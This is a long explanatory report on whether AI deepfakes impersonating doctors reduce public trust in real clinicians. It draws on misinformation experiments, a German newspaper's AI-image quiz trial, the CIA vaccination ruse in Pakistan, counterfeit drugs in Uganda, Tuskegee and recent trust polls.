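Earlier research found the same problem with ordinary misinformation. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The experiments tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, all of which people commonly see in everyday life. These reduced false beliefs but also made people more suspicious of accurate information.

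*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025) combined experiments with 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that people distinguish true news from false quite well when asked to, with a difference of 1.12 standard deviations in their accuracy ratings. They were also somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by 0.32 standard deviations. If people already lean towards doubt, a campaign that only urges more caution pushes them towards more doubt than they need. The American Psychological Association's statement is more encouraging about "prebunking", which teaches people common manipulation techniques in advance, and cites a meta-analysis in which this kind of training improved discernment overall.

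Of these studies, *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* is the closest to medicine because it concerns news about cancer. It compared general tips with tips specific to health. The general tips worked across different kinds of news, but the health tips also made American adults more suspicious of accurate cancer stories. People with the most false beliefs about cancer benefited most. A warning about fake doctors might therefore be most helpful to people who already follow them and most harmful to people who were getting sound advice. The study didn't involve deepfakes or measure trust in doctors.

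### A newspaper that warned its own readers

All of these experiments recorded survey answers. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) also recorded people's behavior in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. They worked with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers, where one of the four researchers works.

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper offered a quiz by email to subscribers and in a pop-up window to 1% of visitors to its website. Nearly all of the 17,199 people who took it were subscribers. A random half saw three pairs of pictures and tried to tell which were AI-generated. The others saw similar real photographs and guessed which countries they were taken in.

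Readers got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz and 88% in the country quiz. Each AI question had four choices (left, right, both or none), so blind guessing would have scored about 25%. Only 207 of nearly 8,500 people got all three AI questions right.

Immediately afterwards, readers who had taken the AI quiz were 0.3 standard deviations more concerned about misinformation. They also trusted the news less, by 0.1 standard deviations in the paper's summary, which uses an index of all six outlets and platforms in the survey. A July 2026 presentation of the experiment gives the results for each outlet and platform.

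| Outlet or platform | Average trust (0 to 3) | Change after the AI quiz | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.90 | −0.019 | −0.06 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.79 | −0.023 | −0.05 |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.79 | −0.049 | −0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.74 | −0.047 | −0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.25 | −0.020 | −0.04 |
| X | 0.24 | −0.031 | −0.06 |

Trust fell in every source, including Süddeutsche Zeitung, the newspaper that had supplied the quiz. Its drop was equivalent to two in every hundred readers lowering their rating by one step. This looks like mild general scepticism, since readers didn't single out social media, where AI images circulate most freely.

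The researchers tracked about 6,000 of these people's visits to the newspaper's website. In the three days after the quiz, those who had taken the AI version visited about 2.5% more often than those who had taken the other version. The difference then shrank, and from the sixth day on it was no longer statistically significant. The increase came from heavy readers, who already visited more than eleven times a day, while light readers' visits didn't change.

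In Campante (2025), *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, readers who had taken the AI quiz were 1.1 percentage points more likely to still subscribe five months later, which cut cancellations by about a third. That is about 35 subscribers, with roughly 3,000 people in each group. The result is statistically significant, and the team had named subscriptions as an outcome before the experiment began, but a difference of 35 people needs repeating before anyone relies on it. A further survey in February 2026, with a different sample, found no effect on concern or trust. Its respondents gave the newspaper an average trust score of 2.997 out of 3, so their trust had almost no room to rise.

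The team has already run a larger experiment. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for trials, describes how the newspaper emailed some subscribers an article with a quiz on spotting deepfake videos. Others received an unrelated article, and a third group received nothing. According to the entry, the planned sample grew from about 100,000 subscribers to about 150,000, and the emails went out between 26 September and 1 October 2025. The entry lists no results, and the July 2026 presentation doesn't mention the trial. The main outcomes are visits and subscriptions, so the results may reveal little about trust. They should show whether teaching readers to spot fakes has the same effect on their behaviour as showing them that they can't.

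### How trust can fall while use rises

Campante and colleagues explain their result with a model in which readers want accurate information and use a source less when it makes more errors. AI fakes make every source less accurate. A newspaper that checks its material keeps out some of the extra errors, so it becomes slightly less reliable while its competitors become much less reliable. Survey answers about trust reflect the newspaper's own decline, but readers choose what to read by comparing it with the alternatives.

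Suppose, with invented numbers, that the variance of a newspaper's errors is 1 and that of a social media feed's is 4. A reader who weights each source by the inverse of its variance, a standard way to combine independent estimates, gives the newspaper 80% of the weight. Fakes then add 4 to the feed's variance but only 0.4 to the newspaper's, because its editors keep out nine tenths of the added error. The newspaper's variance is now 1.4, so it deserves less trust than before, but its weight rises to 85%. If its editors kept out only half of the added error, its variance would be 3 and its weight would fall to 73%. Fakes therefore raise a trusted source's weight only if it keeps most of them out.

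The model fits the results, but so do other explanations. Readers may have come back because they were grateful for an interesting warning, or because the newspaper now seemed to care about the problem. Campante and colleagues found evidence against some alternatives, such as that the extra visits did not come through social media and that readers didn't click on more articles about AI. But they can't tell whether readers came back because the newspaper had become more valuable relative to other sources or because they felt goodwill towards it for sending the quiz. The model might also have predicted that these readers would say they'd pay more for news than the control group, but they did not.

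People may distrust genuine sources partly because they feel unable to tell them from fakes. *The Modality-Congruent Carryover Effect* (Choi, 2026), a two-wave experiment, found that people who had trouble identifying fake celebrity news became less confident in their own judgement, which lowered the credibility they gave to later, unrelated items. The newspaper's quiz was well suited to producing that feeling. Readers who found it hard showed larger increases in concern and in visits, though difficulty was not randomly assigned.

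For doctors, the best result of a shift towards sources people can verify would be that patients who lose faith in online health videos phone the clinic more often. Those patients might still rate doctors slightly lower in a survey, so a small fall in polled trust would be a poor guide to whether people have stopped listening to doctors.

### What a test with a clinic would measure

A health service could copy the experiment by emailing some patients a quiz on telling fake doctors from real ones, and others a quiz on general health knowledge. A third group would get no email, to show the effect of getting one at all. The researchers would then ask everyone how much they trust their own doctor, doctors in general, doctors' videos online and messages from the clinic, and track what patients did over the next year.

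Choosing an outcome to measure is harder here than it was for the newspaper. Someone with diabetes will probably keep collecting metformin whatever they think of the clinic, so the number of prescriptions collected may barely change. Researchers would learn more from actions that patients can easily skip, such as replying to a text reminder, accepting a video consultation or booking a screening test after an invitation. If replies to genuine texts fell and nothing replaced them, the warning would have led patients to miss some care. If replies fell while phone calls to the clinic rose, patients would have moved to a channel where they could check who was speaking.

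More contact isn't always a good sign, because patients might be calling out of worry or, like Jonathan Shaw's patients, to ask about a fake treatment. The clinic would therefore need to record why people phoned. It would also need to mix some harmless fake messages with the real ones, much as employers send mock phishing emails to staff, to tell whether patients were ignoring only the fakes or genuine texts as well.

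The test would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 96% to 97% in the share of patients who stay with a clinic. It should include some people who rarely see a doctor. The newspaper's light readers didn't visit it more often after the warning, and people without a regular doctor may likewise have no trusted source to return to after giving up on online ones.

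## Did impersonation of health workers lower trust before AI?

Nobody seems to have run that test with a clinic, but events in Pakistan created something like it. In July 2011, Pakistanis learned that American spies had used a vaccination drive as cover. A national household survey recorded which children were vaccinated before and after the news, so it shows what parents did, which is better evidence than what they say about trust.

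### A real doctor with a false purpose

In the summer of 2010 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted DNA from the children there to compare with that of his sister, who had died in Boston. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) describes how the agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers who knew nothing about the spying. In March 2011 the team began giving hepatitis B vaccine to children in a poor neighbourhood without the health authorities' knowledge. A few weeks later it moved to the rich suburb where the compound stood. One nurse reportedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether the team obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and on 11 July the Guardian revealed the ruse.

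This differed from impersonation by a clone of David Taylor-Robinson because only the stated purpose was false. Afridi was a doctor, his staff were health workers, and as far as anyone knows the vaccine was safe.

The Pakistani Taliban, an Islamist militant movement, had campaigned against vaccination since the early 2000s, according to Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's brief for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. One Taliban leader had called the polio programme a plot to make Muslims impotent. After the Guardian's report, the Taliban stepped up the campaign, and a religious edict of June 2012 cited Afridi as evidence that polio workers could be spies.

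### Comparing children and districts

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used survey records for 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. Earlier surveys showed that most children who get a first dose of polio vaccine get it within three months of birth, so parents of children born before March 2011 had mostly made the decision before the news. Parents of children born after the news made it knowing about the ruse. The researchers left out children born between March 2011 and the news. For measles vaccine, which children receive from nine months of age, they left out everyone born in the year before the news.

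Comparing older and younger children isn't enough, because other things in Pakistan changed during those months. So the researchers also compared districts, using the 2008 vote share of a coalition of Islamist parties whose voters tended to sympathise with the Taliban. Parents in districts where the coalition did well were more likely to hear the propaganda and to believe it. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one kind of district from the change in the other. If vaccination had stayed at 50% where support was low and fallen from 45% to 35% where it was high (invented numbers), the estimated effect would be a fall of 10 points. The actual calculation uses every level of support at once:

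vaccinated = β × (born after the news × Islamist support) + district + month of birth + age + other controls

The district term removes lasting differences between districts, such as geography, and the month-of-birth term removes changes that affected the whole country. β is then the extra change for each standard deviation of Islamist support.

| First dose | Children with a recorded dose | Change per standard deviation of support | Change as a share of the average |
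|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | −5.8 points | −14% |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45.3% | −5.4 points | −12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | −5.4 points | −19% |

The 2021 working paper reports these results as a decline of 12% to 20% per standard deviation of Islamist support. The published article, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), gives a larger decline of 23% to 39% because it compares districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support with districts at the 10th, which are about two standard deviations apart. For polio, the gap between those districts is roughly 11 percentage points.

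Neither range estimates the fall in vaccination across Pakistan as a whole, because the month-of-birth term absorbs any change common to all districts. The method would therefore miss a loss of trust that was the same everywhere. A simpler plot suggests that any such loss was small. In the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, the share of vaccinated children at each age was similar before and after the news.

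The comparison also depends on vaccination rates in the two kinds of district having followed similar trends before the news, and they did among children born before it. A bigger worry is that the researchers counted a dose only if the interviewer saw it on the child's vaccination card, because parents' memories are unreliable. A child whose polio drops were given in a door-to-door drive and never recorded on a card would therefore count as unvaccinated. Only 3.6% of parents said their child had received no polio vaccine, and that share was lower in the survey after the news. The researchers think parents overstated vaccination. They found that changes in card ownership didn't differ across districts, but some of the fall in recorded vaccinations could still come from changes in record-keeping.

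Polio cases suggest a real fall. Each standard deviation increase in Islamist support was associated with 0.83 more cases per district per year, compared with an average of 0.89. This evidence is rougher because it covers only four separate years. One of them was 2014, when militants had already been killing vaccination workers for two years.

### Whether the distrust spread to other care

To test whether parents who avoided vaccinators still trusted doctors, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann looked at children who had been ill in the two weeks before the survey. On average, 92.3% of their families had consulted the formal medical sector. After the news, that share fell by 6 percentage points per standard deviation of Islamist support, and families turned more to spiritual healers, homeopaths and chemists. The share of births with a traditional birth attendant rose by 3.8 percentage points, from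 an average of 33%.

Some of this fall may be the same distrust of vaccinators counted again, rather than distrust spreading to doctors. The "formal medical sector" here includes hospitals and clinics, but also Lady Health Workers, local women who visit homes, advise on family planning and give the vaccines. The number of births in health facilities didn't change either, so the families who switched to traditional attendants would probably have given birth at home anyway. There is good evidence that distrust reached the workers who resembled Afridi's team, but only weak evidence that it reached hospital doctors.

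### The ruse, the propaganda and older distrust

One fake drive in one city is a tiny share of the vaccination work in a country with about 110,000 Lady Health Workers. By the earlier reasoning about the share of fakes, it should barely have changed what a careful parent believed, although one exposed spying operation is some reason to suspect others. That small change is not enough to explain an 11-point gap in polio vaccination.

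Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann favour propaganda as the explanation. Using a 2013 survey of 7,648 people in 79 districts, they found that vaccination fell most where people don't follow Pakistani newspapers and television. Those outlets covered the ruse well, so if the news itself had caused the drop, vaccination should have fallen most where people do follow them. Vaccination also fell more where more people both supported the Taliban and got their news mainly from religious leaders.

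That argument is incomplete because mainstream outlets generally defended vaccines, so their readers heard a rebuttal along with the news of the ruse. The ruse might have frightened everyone, and the rebuttal might have calmed only those who heard it. The media survey also came two years after the disclosure, which by then may have changed whom people trusted.

The difference between boys and girls is stronger evidence that the rumours reduced vaccination. First doses of polio vaccine fell by 4.5 points per standard deviation for boys and 7.3 for girls, and full courses fell by 3.6 points for boys and 9.2 for girls. Parents who had heard only about spies would have had no reason to treat sons and daughters differently, but one recurring rumour was that vaccines would sterilise Muslim girls. Another possible explanation is that reluctant families made the effort only for their sons. The best-known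 rumours concerned polio, but the gap was about as large for the diphtheria vaccine as for the first polio dose. Parents may have extended the rumour to all vaccines or neglected their daughters' care.

Older distrust is the hardest cause to isolate. The method controls for any constant level of distrust in a district, but not for how that distrust made people readier to believe the new story. No district had the propaganda without the ruse, or the ruse without years of earlier propaganda, so the study can't show how much each contributed. It does give some reason to rule out differences in vaccination drives and fear of reprisals as causes. Changes in the number of drives didn't differ across districts, and the estimates stayed the same when the researchers accounted for fighting that involved the Taliban, which makes fear of reprisals less likely.

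The damage eased fairly soon. The effect was smaller for children born after mid-2012, even though attacks on vaccinators began around then. Vaccinators had started working with local religious leaders and carrying books and phone videos of rulings that vaccines are permitted. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest this as one explanation but couldn't test it.

### Fake malaria drugs in Uganda

Fakes can also be common without anyone running a campaign about them. In *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?*, Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) sent mystery shoppers to buy malaria drugs from Ugandan drug shops and tested the pills with a laser scanner. In villages where the researchers hadn't intervened, 36.8% of shops sold fakes, meaning pills without the ingredients they should contain. Ten people also inspected the packs and pills by eye, but their judgements explained only 3%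 of the variation in quality.

At the start of the study, about a quarter of households thought the nearest shop sold fake malaria drugs, yet most households that used the recommended drug bought it from private shops. One reason is that bad drugs are hard to detect. Most people diagnose malaria themselves and many are wrong, so a patient who doesn't recover may never have had malaria, and one who does recover may credit a worthless pill. Someone who buys a probiotic promoted by a fake doctor has much the same difficulty telling whether it works.

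In half of the 99 villages, chosen at random, a charity recruited a local woman to sell genuine malaria drugs at 20–30% below the usual price. About a year later, the share of existing shops selling fakes in these villages was less than half that in the others. Households in the villages with a saleswoman were also about 20% less likely to believe that the nearest shop sold fakes. The saleswomen had no training about fake drugs, so people had probably noticed the improvement themselves or inferred it from the presence of an honest rival. The belief data come from a small sample (26 villages at the end of the study) and concern shopkeepers, not clinicians, but they suggest that suspicion can fall when fakes become rarer, as well as rise when they become more common.

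### When the real doctors were at fault

Real doctors carried out the deception Americans cite most often in discussions of medical mistrust. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied hundreds of poor Black men with syphilis near Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment, including penicillin after it had become standard. The doctors said they were treating the men for "bad blood". A journalist exposed the study in 1972.

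In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) used the method from the Pakistan study with one more comparison. They compared older Black men with white men or Black women, before and after the 1972 disclosure, at different distances from Tuskegee. Each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee was associated with 1.29 fewer contacts with doctors a year relative to white men, and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women. They estimated that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the gap with white men in 1980.

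Others dispute this. Aaron Carroll, in a column that The Incidental Economist republished, found it hard to believe that Black women didn't share the men's fears. He also noted that a circle around Tuskegee takes in most of the Deep South, where Black men could have had worse access to care for many reasons. Alsan and Wanamaker partly answer the point about geography, since distance from Tuskegee gave a larger effect than distance from 92% to 98% of the other places they tried. The economist Robert Kaestner's reanalysis, *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, found no credible evidence that the study raised Black men's mortality. The direct evidence on trust is also thin. It comes from a single 1998 survey, in which men closer to Tuskegee trusted doctors less, so it can't show that trust fell in 1972.

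However much Tuskegee lowered trust in doctors, the distrust was a response to what doctors had done, while a fake video of a doctor gives no comparable evidence about the real doctor.

### Which features AI impersonation shares

| Feature | Pakistan | Uganda | Tuskegee | Cloned or invented doctors online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who deceived people | A foreign state, through a local doctor | Drug suppliers and perhaps shopkeepers | The state's own doctors | Mostly anonymous sellers |
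| Did real health workers take part? | Yes, most of them unaware | No, the sellers were shopkeepers | Yes | No |
| Physical contact | Injections | Pills | Blood draws and spinal taps | None, though a pill may follow |
| Could a patient have found out by checking? | No | Hardly | Hardly | Often, by asking the doctor or the hospital |
| Campaign to spread distrust | Yes | No | None comparable | Some sellers attack doctors |

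The largest difference from AI impersonation is that real health workers took part in the Pakistani campaign. A mother could have confirmed that the woman at her door was a trained health worker and still have been helping a spy agency, because the worker herself didn't know of its involvement. Doubting genuine vaccinators therefore made some sense, since checking their identity couldn't rule this out. When a patient asks Jonathan Shaw whether he made the video about metformin, he can say no. The nearest AI equivalent to Afridi would be a licensed doctor who is paid to let a supplement company use their face in AI-generated videos.

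Physical contact probably made the Pakistani case worse, because a parent can't undo a stranger's injection of their baby, while someone who doubts a video can scroll past it. Skipping a vaccine also has no immediate consequences, so even slight suspicion may change what a parent does. Preventive advice from real doctors online has the same weakness, since a viewer who ignores it won't feel any worse that week.

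The state's role mattered because people had heard for years that vaccines were a Western plot, and now they had a real one to point to. An anonymous probiotic seller who uses AI to impersonate doctors doesn't confirm a similar rumour about a health service, but that would change if a government were found to be doing it.

AI impersonation could come to resemble the Pakistani case through a similar campaign against real health workers. In Pakistan, vaccination fell where people had a trusted voice telling them what the ruse meant, and it held roughly steady elsewhere. Most publicity about fake doctors comes from medical bodies and fact-checkers, who tell people that the real doctor is innocent. But sellers have a motive to turn viewers against real doctors, as the fake Shaw and "Dr. Claire" videos seemed meant to do. If distrust of impostors spreads to genuine clinicians, the Pakistani evidence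 suggests looking for it first among people who were already suspicious of doctors and who follow someone eager to confirm their suspicions.

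## What do surveys show about trust in clinicians as deepfakes spread?

Polls taken since fake doctors became common mostly don't show a large-scale loss of trust in real ones. Large majorities still trust their own doctor, and the share of people who find doctors trustworthy has barely changed across roughly 30 countries since 2022. The exception is the United States, where doctors' reputation is well below its 2019 level, but much of the fall from its pandemic peak came in 2021, before anyone could cheaply make a convincing fake doctor. Polls are much better at detecting a change in trust than at explaining it, and none of these pollsters questioned the same people before and after they came across a fake.

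### Trust in a person's own doctor

The most detailed recent survey is Edelman's *Special Report Trust and Health* (2026). Edelman is a public relations firm that advises organisations on how to earn trust, so it benefits from publicity about problems with trust. It surveyed 16,009 people online in 16 countries, about 1,000 in each, between 28 February and 11 March 2026. Respondents used a nine-point scale to rate how much they trusted various people to tell the truth about health and about ways to protect the public. Edelman counted the top four points as trust.

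| Whom people rated | Share who trust them, 2026 | Change since 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| My doctor | 80% | −2 |
| Medical scientists and experts | 73% | −4 |
| My friends and family | 64% | −9 |
| Global health authorities | 61% | −4 |
| My chief executive (employees only) | 49% | −8 |
| Government leaders | 44% | −6 |
| Healthcare chief executives | 44% | −7 |
| Journalists | 38% | −6 |

Edelman tests yearly changes at the 99% level, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a change less than one time in a hundred. The two-point fall for "my doctor" very likely meets that standard, and the larger falls easily do. If the 2025 sample was about as large, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.45 points, so a two-point fall is more than four standard errors. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because this calculation assumes random samples and Edelman filled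 quotas online. In a single country, where the margin of error is 4.1 points, a two-point fall could easily be due to chance.

The cause of the fall is less clear. Trust in all eight groups fell, and trust in friends and family fell the most, although supplement sellers have little reason to impersonate them. Answers to other questions in the same survey hardly changed. Trust in local health authorities to "do what is right" and trust in the media to address people's health needs each rose two points, while trust in national health authorities to do what is right stayed at 69%. People may have become warier of health advice from anyone, or the fall may reflect who joined the online panel that year.

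People's confidence in their ability to find answers about health and make informed decisions fell much more. In the nine countries with figures going back to 2022, between 59% and 61% of people said they were confident each year until 2026, when only 51% did. The fall from 2025 was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 countries. Across all 16, it was 15 points among people aged 55 and over, compared with 7 among those under 35.

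This result looks most like an effect of fakes. In the German experiment on deepfake news, simply taking part made people less confident that they could tell real from fake. But the survey question doesn't mention fakes, and people could feel lost because governments and doctors disagree about vaccines, or because a chatbot and a pharmacist told them different things. The sudden drop after four flat years also doesn't fit well with fake doctors, which spread more gradually.

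The survey also found that people who believed several disputed or false health claims trusted their own doctors about as much as people who believed none. Edelman asked people in 13 countries about six claims, such as that raw milk is healthier than pasteurised milk and that governments use vaccines to control population. Among those who believed three or more, 78% trusted their own doctor, compared with 79% of those who believed none. Those who believed three or more were also more likely to trust online creators with medical training (52%, compared with 29%).

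Invented experts pose as this kind of creator, so the people most receptive to them may be those who trust doctors and would like to hear from more of them. Some of the pattern may come from people who tend to agree with any survey question, since the believers also gave their chief executives much higher ratings.

### The reputation of the profession

A survey question about "my doctor" could miss a loss of trust in doctors generally. The polling company Ipsos (2026) asks online samples how trustworthy they find various professions. Doctors ranked first in its September 2026 index, which covers 23,537 adults in 31 countries, according to Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026). They also ranked first in 2024 (Ipsos, *Trustworthiness*, 2024) and in 2022 (Ipsos, *Doctors and scientists are seen as the world's most trustworthy professions*, 2022). In an early edition, they ranked just behind scientists (Ipsos,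 *It's a fact, scientists are the most trusted people in world*).

Ipsos asks people in Britain whether they "generally trust" each profession to tell the truth. For its *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), it interviewed 1,022 people aged 16 and over by telephone between 5 and 11 November 2025. Ipsos (2024) gives the previous year's figure.

American polls show more movement. Each December, Gallup asks people to rate the honesty and ethical standards of various professions, and reports the share who answer "very high" or "high". *Americans' Ratings of U.S. Professions Stay Historically Low* covers the December 2024 poll, and *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings* covers the poll of 1–15 December 2025. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, asks how much people trust their own doctor or health care provider for reliable information. Its latest figure apparently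 comes from a poll of 1,321 adults in late June 2026. Its January poll of 1,426 found a similar share.

| Place and question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 32 countries: doctors are trustworthy | 56% (early edition), 59% (2022), 58% (2024) | 58% (September 2026) |
| Britain: doctors generally tell the truth | 85% (2023), 88% (2024) | 85% (November 2025) |
| United States: doctors' honesty and ethics are high or very high | 65% (2019), 77% (2020), 67% (2021), 53% (2024) | 57% (December 2025) |
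| United States: at least a fair amount of trust in own doctor | Similar in January 2026 | 86% (summer 2026) |

The international figures have changed little, though the countries vary between editions and an average can hide rises and falls that cancel out. In Britain, the three-point fall in 2025 reversed the previous year's rise and is about as large as chance could produce with samples of 1,000. Trust fell in 20 of the 25 professions that Ipsos asked about in both years, with the largest drop, 11 points, for the police. Generation Z and baby boomers were about equally likely to trust doctors to tell the truth (85% and 86%). Only 6% of the public trusted social media influencers to tell the truth.

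Some 2026 articles still quote the American low of 53% from 2024 as current. Gallup's 2025 figure is 57%, a rise that could be chance if it polled its usual thousand or so people. Either way, doctors' reputation did not keep falling in 2025, the year someone deepfaked David Taylor-Robinson. The gap between Gallup's 57% and the other American poll's 86% mostly reflects the different questions. Gallup's figure leaves out people who rate doctors' ethics as "average", but those people may still trust a family doctor a fair amount.

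Survey results on trust in scientists can depend heavily on the wording of the question. Ipsos found that 81% of people in Britain trusted scientists to tell the truth in 2025, up two points in a year. But in a larger survey of 5,281 adults between February and July 2025, only 70% agreed that scientists want to make life better for the average person, down from 82% in 2019. Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* based its headline on the larger survey. People may think that scientists are truthful but care less about ordinary people.

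The widest academic study, by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, covers scientists too. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found average trust of 3.62 on a five-point scale. Its answers date from 2022 and 2023, which makes it a useful baseline for later surveys, but a single round can't show a trend.

### The pandemic, politics and access to care

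The change in Americans' trust in doctors depends heavily on the starting year. Gallup's rating for doctors has fallen by 20 points since 2020 and by 8 since 2019, but has risen by 4 since 2024. The pandemic raised doctors' standing elsewhere too. World Economic Forum (2021) reports a seven-point rise in the Ipsos international index between 2019 and 2021. Declines measured from the pandemic peak are therefore partly a return to normal.

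American doctors' ratings have fallen below their pre-pandemic level, but so have those of other professions. Pharmacists' rating has dropped 18 points from its pandemic peak, nearly as much as doctors', although most of the documented fakes pose as doctors. Across the 11 professions that Gallup has tracked every year since 1999, the average rating is 29%, the lowest on record. Whatever explains the decline for doctors should probably also explain the declines for judges and the clergy, and fake supplement videos don't.

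Politics is a more likely explanation than deepfakes for differences in trust. Democrats and Democratic leaners rate doctors' ethics 16 points higher than Republicans do. In Britain, 94% of Labour and Conservative supporters trust doctors to tell the truth, compared with 76% of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Trust in health agencies has followed changes of government. According to KFF's *Health Information and Trust Polling Dashboard* (2026), Republicans' trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, fell sharply after the pandemic began, and Democrats' trust dropped after Donald Trump's re-election and the appointment of Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary.

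The Edelman figures show the same dependence on national events. In a single year, trust in national health authorities fell by 13 points in China and 9 in the United States but rose by 11 in Brazil. Fakes cross borders easily, so they are unlikely to explain such different changes unless some countries saw far more of them than others.

Changes in access to care can change the figures even if nobody changes their mind. In an invented example, 85% of people with a regular doctor say they trust "my doctor", as do 60% of people without one, who may be thinking of whoever they saw last. If 20 in 100 people have no regular doctor, the overall figure is 80%. If that number rises to 28 because clinics close or insurance gets more expensive, the figure falls to 78%, the same fall as in the Edelman survey, with no loss of trust in either group. Pollsters could check for this by reporting the two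 groups separately.

The effect of fake doctors might also be too small for these polls to detect. If one person in ten came across fake doctors or warnings about them, and one in twenty of those stopped trusting doctors, national trust would fall by half a point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small from 85%, a pollster would need about 80,000 people in each of two polls. The Edelman sample could detect a fall of about 1.25 points, and a typical national poll only a fall of four or five points. The flat trends are therefore evidence against a large effect on trust in the whole profession, but they can't rule out a small one. In a country of 60 million, a half-point fall could still mean 300,000 people losing trust in doctors.

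### Young adults who blame doctors

A Harris Poll survey for the drug company Bayer comes closest of any poll to linking false information with distrust of doctors. It questioned 2,023 American adults online from 4 to 6 February 2026. ReachMD's *Survey Highlights Misinformation's Growing Impact on Public Trust and Health Perception* (2026) reports that 48% of those aged 18 to 34 attributed health misinformation to medical doctors, and 43% to scientists. HealthDay's *U.S. medicine, science facing an online misinformation siege, poll concludes* reports that "as a result" 16% of this age group somewhat or completely distrust doctors.

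A single poll can't support the causal claim in "as a result", because young adults who already distrusted doctors would naturally blame them for false information too. The figures also suggest that blame and distrust often don't go together. Even if every young adult who distrusts doctors also blames them, 32% of young adults blame doctors without distrusting them, or two thirds of those who blame doctors.

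People could also have very different things in mind when they blame doctors for misinformation. Some real doctors do sell useless cures online. Some viewers may have seen an AI-generated doctor give bad advice and taken it for a real one. People who believe vaccines are dangerous will regard ordinary medical advice as misinformation. The reported answers don't distinguish these cases, but asking people to describe the last false claim they heard from a doctor, and where they heard it, would help.

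A Canadian survey fits a loss of trust in online health information better than a loss of trust in physicians. Abacus Data surveyed 5,000 Canadians online from 3 to 13 November 2025 for the Canadian Medical Association, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). Muskoka411's *Doctors Warn* reports that 69% said the increase in false health information had made them sceptical of any health information online, even from sources they think they should trust. But 85% trusted physicians to help them navigate health information, so at least 54% must have given both answers.

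The results show general scepticism about online health information alongside strong trust in doctors, as one would expect if deepfakes reduced trust in online information but not in doctors. But the reported finding combines a cause with an effect, so a person who has always ignored online health advice might agree with it simply because it describes their attitude. The survey also covers all kinds of false information, not only deepfakes, and its sponsor represents doctors, whom it found to be highly trusted. An earlier survey for the Canadian Medical Association found that 81% of people trusted physicians most to provide health information, but the wording differs too much to compare that figure with the 85%.

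Americans were already wary of health information on social media before the latest fakes. In a 2024 federal survey that KFF describes, 78% of social media users believed the health information there was false or misleading, yet 21.6% had made at least one health decision based on something they saw there. Stated distrust therefore doesn't reliably predict what people do, as the experiment with the Munich newspaper's readers also suggested.

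### Why people who report more deepfakes may be more cynical

Some researchers ask people how often they have seen deepfakes and how much they distrust the news. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, has run surveys about deepfakes in several countries. Such surveys address the question more directly than trends in trust do, because researchers can compare people who report different amounts of exposure. But a link between reported exposure and cynicism is hard to interpret, because cynicism can affect how much exposure people report.

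A survey question about exposure to deepfakes partly measures general scepticism, so the answers would correlate with distrust of the media even if deepfakes had no effect on anyone. Suppose two people watch the same 50 doctors' videos, of which 10 are fake (the numbers are invented). A trusting viewer spots 3 of the fakes, wrongly suspects 2 genuine videos, and reports seeing 5 deepfakes. A cynical viewer spots 7 of the fakes, wrongly suspects 15 genuine videos, and reports seeing 22. The survey would record more than four times as much exposure for the cynical viewer.

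Cynical people may see more actual deepfakes, much as people who distrust hospitals may follow more sellers of miracle cures. People who spend hours a day online may also be more exposed and more cynical for separate reasons. Statistical adjustment for age, politics and time online helps with the second problem but does little about the first.

A better survey would question the same people several times and, with their permission, record the videos they watched, so that measuring exposure wouldn't depend on what they remembered or suspected. Researchers could also compare trust before and after scammers clone a particular doctor. When the fake Jonathan Shaw video spread, for example, they could have compared the change in trust among patients at the Baker Institute with the change at a diabetes clinic whose doctors nobody had copied. The institute would need to have been asking its patients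 about trust already, because nobody knows in advance which doctor a scammer will choose.

### What doctors report about their patients

Surveys of doctors sound much more alarming than surveys of patients. The Physicians Foundation, a US non-profit, and the medical website Medscape surveyed more than 1,000 US physicians in March 2026 for *The Effect of Misinformation and Disinformation* (2026). Seven in ten said that over the past year they had met patients whom false information had influenced moderately or very much, according to Gliadkovskaya's *Docs are seeing more patients influenced by mis- and disinformation* (2026). The share who said that false information significantly affected the quality of care rose from 57% to 65% in a year, according to Medical Economics' *Medical misinformation is eroding quality of care, trust between physicians and patients* (2026).

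According to EMARKETER's *Health misinformation fuels treatment refusal and weakens doctor-patient trust*, 34% of the doctors surveyed said that misinformation often or very often caused breakdowns in trust. More said it often or very often led patients not to follow treatment (49%) or to refuse recommended care (45%).

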